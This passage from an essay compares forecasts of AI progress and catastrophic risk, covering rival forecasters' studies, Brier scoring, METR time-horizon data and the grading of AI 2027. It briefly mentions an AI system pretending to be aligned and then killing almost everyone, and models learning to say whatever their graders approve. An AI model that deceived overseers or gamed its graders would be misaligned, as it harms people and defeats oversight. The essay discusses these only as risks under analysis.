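| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
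| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result because it shows that some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. Several of them objected to being called sceptics. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

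The agreement may be shallower than it looks, because the list mixes extinction with much milder harm, so two people could both say 30% while expecting very different things. Even so, the sceptics' 7.6% is more useful than their 0.12% for judging whether society should prepare for serious harm from AI this century.

Both groups also thought that AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics said that the last few per cent of tasks could take a very long time to automate, as they had with self-driving cars. They also said that robots would lag behind software and that people might decide not to use such systems widely. So the dispute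 is partly about how soon mental ability turns into power over the physical world. Grace raised the same question when she compared the Stone Age genius with the average American.

They also disagreed about what AI systems would want. Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every cockroach, even those living far from people. This is a good intuition pump against the idea that a powerful species sets out to destroy weaker ones. But the concerned group mostly feared destruction as a side effect, and the intuition changes if the example is instead an animal that lives only in a forest people want to clear.

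Rosenberg and colleagues found that differences not specific to AI underlay these forecasts. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that a species several hundred thousand years old would die out within a century, while for the concerned group it was that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves. This is again the dispute over reference classes, and no event before 2030 would settle it.

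A participant called Teshi described two ways of calculating the risk that give opposite answers. Sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiply the probabilities, and get a small chance of extinction. Concerned people do the same with everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and get a small chance of survival. Carlsmith's premises and the four survival stories differ in the same way. The participants could have tried each other's lists. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% using one list and 30% using the other would have learned that neither estimate was a stable opinion.

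### A joint statement from rival forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, while *AI 2027* describes a superintelligence that takes over within a few years. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two sides agreed on.

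The statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They agreed, for example, that AI systems might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that companies should be more open about safety. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret.

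Their most useful agreement concerns strong AGI, their term for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and more cheaply. All of them expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also accept that the results will not be normal if somebody builds and deploys it within the next decade. Neither side has conceded anything about what will happen, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework would have failed in that case.

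They still disagree about how likely it is. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI, and they expect progress to speed up dramatically once AI can do AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from their side, calls this disagreement "paradigmatic" because this acceleration would invalidate most calculations about what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can learn many skills only through use in the real world, which would limit the acceleration. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

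The speed of the loop would make a good crux, and the Forecasting Research Institute's participants had already considered a similar one. Their second-best question for reducing disagreement was whether the computing power needed for the best results in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone agreed that such a drop would be a bad sign, since it would probably mean that AI was improving itself.

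Many of the statement's agreements are weak because they are only about what might happen. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of beating experts on most tests by 2028 can sign the same sentence as someone who gives it a 90% chance. If each of the five had written down probabilities, they might have found the near-term disagreements that the workshop missed.

### Help from AI

Finding cruxes takes a lot of work. The sceptics alone spent around 80 hours each, and moderators attended about 35 hours of calls. AI could reduce this work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a dispute between psychologists about whether members of a minority stand out so much that observers overestimate their numbers. The lead author, Barbara Mellers, had arbitrated one of Kahneman's own collaborations, and her co-authors include scientists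 with opposing views of the effect.

A dispute about perception suits the method well, because the opponents can run an experiment within weeks and see who was right. In the dispute about AI risk, a model could still do some of the preparation. Koçak and colleagues have shown that models can find the premises on which two speakers disagree, and a model could then suggest several observable events for each premise. To test these suggestions, organisers could mix them with those of human moderators, hide which came from whom, and use the Forecasting Research Institute's scores to see whose questions removed more of the disagreement.

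Using a model as the arbiter would be less sensible than using it to make suggestions. Both sides have to trust the arbiter, and here one side suspects that such models learn to say whatever their graders will approve. Suggestions need less trust because either side can reject the bad ones.

### Why so few people moved

One possible reason the estimates moved so little is how the participants were chosen. The organisers looked for people with opposite views who could defend them well, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments. People who might have changed their minds easily had either done so already or never qualified. The study therefore gives little evidence about how someone with a 3% estimate who had never thought much about the question would respond. A second study could recruit such people at random and give them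 the same calls and readings.

The near-term questions were also weak, partly for mathematical reasons. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, so no question could have been expected to move sceptics that far often. The questions also covered only seven years, a small part of the time until 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question separately and didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising events together, which might move them much further than any single answer suggests.

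This explains why the groups found no decisive test, but differences in worldview better explain why eight weeks of argument had so little effect. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted demonstrations, while the concerned group thought past cases were a poor guide to something so new. Arguments that seemed strong to one group were often of a kind the other had learned to discount.

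It may also have been reasonable for the participants not to change their minds. In Kahneman's method, the opponents design an experiment and then run it. These participants have only done the design, because their questions will not resolve until 2030. They had mostly heard the arguments before, and people shouldn't expect to change their minds without learning anything new. Among scientists who did get new data, only about a third told Isch and colleagues plainly that someone's beliefs had changed.

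But the participants did learn that careful people who understood their arguments still disagreed with them by a factor of about 200. If a sceptic at 0.1% decides that the concerned group's 25% has a 5% chance of being right, the sceptic's estimate should rise to about 1.3%. To stay near 0.1%, the sceptic has to give the other group's judgement well under a 1% chance of being right. Some sceptics may have had good reasons for that, but it requires far more confidence than many of them expressed when they warned that long-range forecasts were unreliable. Deferring to the other side changes a concerned participant's estimate by a much smaller factor, since someone at 25% who gives the sceptics an even chance of being right would fall only to about 13%.

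I would expect the worldviews to explain most of the stability and the lack of new evidence to excuse part of it.

When the questions resolve, the institute can check whether the same 22 people change their estimates as much as they said they would. If a sceptic who said they would rise to 1% stays at 0.1%, the question was never a crux for them. The same is true of a concerned participant who stays at 25% after years without the abilities that METR was looking for.

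## Scoring forecasts against what happened

The opponents in the Forecasting Research Institute's study won't know the answers to their questions until 2030. Other forecasts about AI can already be checked, including some from a larger tournament the institute ran in 2022. They give forecasters a little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein say trustworthy intuition needs. Almost all of this feedback is about how fast AI would improve rather than whether it would be dangerous.

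### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone. They then debated the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning.

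The AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours. The groups were proportionally closer on lesser disasters. For a catastrophe of any kind that kills a tenth of humanity within five years, experts gave 20% and superforecasters 9%. Months of debate, with rewards for being persuasive, did little to bring their estimates closer.

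### How to score a probability

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty based on the outcome. The most common one, the Brier score, is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a 2% forecast gets a penalty of 0.98², or 0.96, and a 40% forecast gets 0.6², or 0.36. A 50% forecast gets 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

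Forecasters scored by squared error minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. Reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 50% would raise it to 0.25, and rounding down to zero would raise it to 0.30. One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, but luck rarely produces a good average over many questions.

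The scoring rule is nearly useless for the question about extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, the AI experts' 3% forecast will receive a penalty of 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% a penalty close to zero. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival wouldn't be much evidence about who was right, since the superforecasters considered it 99.6% likely and the experts 97%. Anyone who wants to judge these estimates by a track record has to use the forecasters' record on other questions and argue that their skill carries over to this one.

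### What both groups missed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. The penalties in the table come from applying the Brier formula to these probabilities, with each result treated as a yes-or-no question.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
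|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

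Someone who answered 50% to all four questions would have scored better than both groups. The experts did less badly than the superforecasters. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. At the average probabilities, a single surprise is only 2.5 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. Treating the four results as independent would exaggerate the difference, making the whole set about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures.

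Another reason for caution is that the experts' better forecasts about AI may owe something to a general optimism about technology as well as to knowledge of the subject. They also expected faster change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

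Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the formula that continued the trend.

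The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long term. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor worried readers can claim that the better forecasters tended to share their view. There could still be a connection, because with only 38 questions luck can affect who ranks as accurate, and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI.

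### Eighteen months of predictions

The tournament's forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT appeared, so they had more of an excuse than later forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from roughly the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened.

| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
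|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
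| AI solves a famous open problem in maths | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were higher than most people's. He gave the last event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, which earns a penalty of 0.86 under the Brier rule. Eric Schmidt, whom sceptics used to quote on switching computers off, was one of the few people to predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

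Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they promised within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

He traces many of his errors to a compromise that seemed reasonable. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a test. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

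Todd's verdict supports his March 2025 argument that artificial general intelligence by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But the outcomes are public, and some of the record favours sceptics. He and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes decades. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

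The scenario *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and an update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%.

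Two of the scenario's authors graded their own predictions, and the results depend on the method and baseline they used. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% or 84%, while the authors' preferred methods give 58% to 66%. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 104% of the pace the authors had intended to predict, but 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Their predictions were at least precise enough to be proved wrong, and although they missed by a quarter or a third, the authors did better than most people who thought the scenario absurd. But the grades cover only the early part of the scenario. Being nearly right about revenue and coding in 2025 does not make it more likely that an AI system will pretend to be aligned and then kill almost everyone, unless the later events follow from the earlier ones.

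### The length of task that AI can do

The most quoted measure of progress comes from METR, the organisation whose evaluations provided the best crux in the institute's study. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by then, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

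METR (2026) explains that a horizon of 27 hours refers to the human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not to how long the model can work unsupervised, and that models usually finish much faster than people. Horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. In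 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows that a single measurement can mislead. In January 2026 her median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks a new model had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's figure for November is close to her original median. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but her main mistake may have been deciding that her forecast was too conservative.

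A more serious objection is that tests with checkable answers overstate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag by only about a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that AI is also improving more slowly on real work.

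METR's own tests of judgement gave similar results. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even so, the intuition that AI would improve slowly has done very badly. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and revenue, and forecasts were too low again after people had been warned. The narrower claim that progress on messy work lags behind progress on tests still stands, but it has less support in AI research, which is itself messy work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as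 fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says this is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo had still judged AI's speed-up of AI research to be behind the scenario's schedule.

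### Speed and danger

This evidence bears on the first of Carlsmith's premises, that it will be possible to build very capable systems that plan. It is much weaker evidence for or against the later ones. If a model reaches gold-medal standard years earlier than forecast, we still don't know whether it will seek power or whether governments will act when it arrives.

People therefore draw different conclusions from the superforecasters' mistakes. Some think the 0.38% estimate no longer deserves special weight. Readers took it seriously because of the superforecasters' record, which was on elections, wars and other short-range questions. If expertise is fractionated, as Kahneman and Klein argue, that skill might not extend to AI. A habit of expecting the world to stay roughly as it is could also produce both a forecast of slow progress and a low estimate of risk, so evidence against the habit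 would count against both.

Others reply that the errors concern only the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises thought powerful AI was likely but expected people to contain a disaster before it became permanent, and no test score contradicts that. Being right about speed also doesn't make someone a good judge of danger. Company leaders' forecasts of speed were close, but few readers who worry about AI would trust them on safety for that reason.

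This reply is right about what the scores show directly, but it treats speed and danger as separate questions, and forecasters do not. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the May and June 2026 wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The middle row comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

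| Experts' estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | not given |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. By their own reasoning, someone who has underestimated the speed of AI progress should also raise their estimate of the risk. The table gives a rough idea of how much, since the experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the superforecasters' 0.38% assumed slow progress throughout, the same multiplier would raise it to 1.9%, which is still below the AI experts' 3% from the same tournament. Extinction is a much narrower outcome than the one in the table, so the true multiplier could be quite different.

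The sceptics in the institute's smaller study have a further reason to raise their estimates, because they expected most of the serious harm from AI to come after 2100. If that timetable is too slow, some of the risk they already accept belongs in this century. The forecasting errors so far thus justify raising the lowest estimates moderately, perhaps by a factor of a few, but not to 25%, because most of the gap between 0.38% and 25% comes from beliefs about alignment and human responses that nobody has yet scored against outcomes.

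### Forecasts about harm and response

LEAP has started to collect forecasts that bear on those beliefs. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore think a serious accident is likely, which fits their answers to Carlsmith's premises. Both experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. How governments and companies respond in the months after it would be the first good evidence on whether early disasters prompt corrections.

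They also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who correctly expected governments to act early therefore gets no credit for it.

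Unclear wording can also spoil a forecast before anyone scores it. LEAP's first report presented answers about slow and rapid progress as probabilities, but the question had asked panellists to predict how other panellists would answer. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after readers pointed this out.

AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and the institute has started to publish risk estimates from a group of leading models. Alexander thinks it is still unclear how well this ability extends to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts. The models have had no more feedback on forecasts of human extinction than people have, so a good record on elections would support their extinction forecasts only if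 the skill carries over.

Their success also tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at this kind of forecasting. Matching the best human forecasters does not refute that prediction, but a clear and lasting lead over them would.
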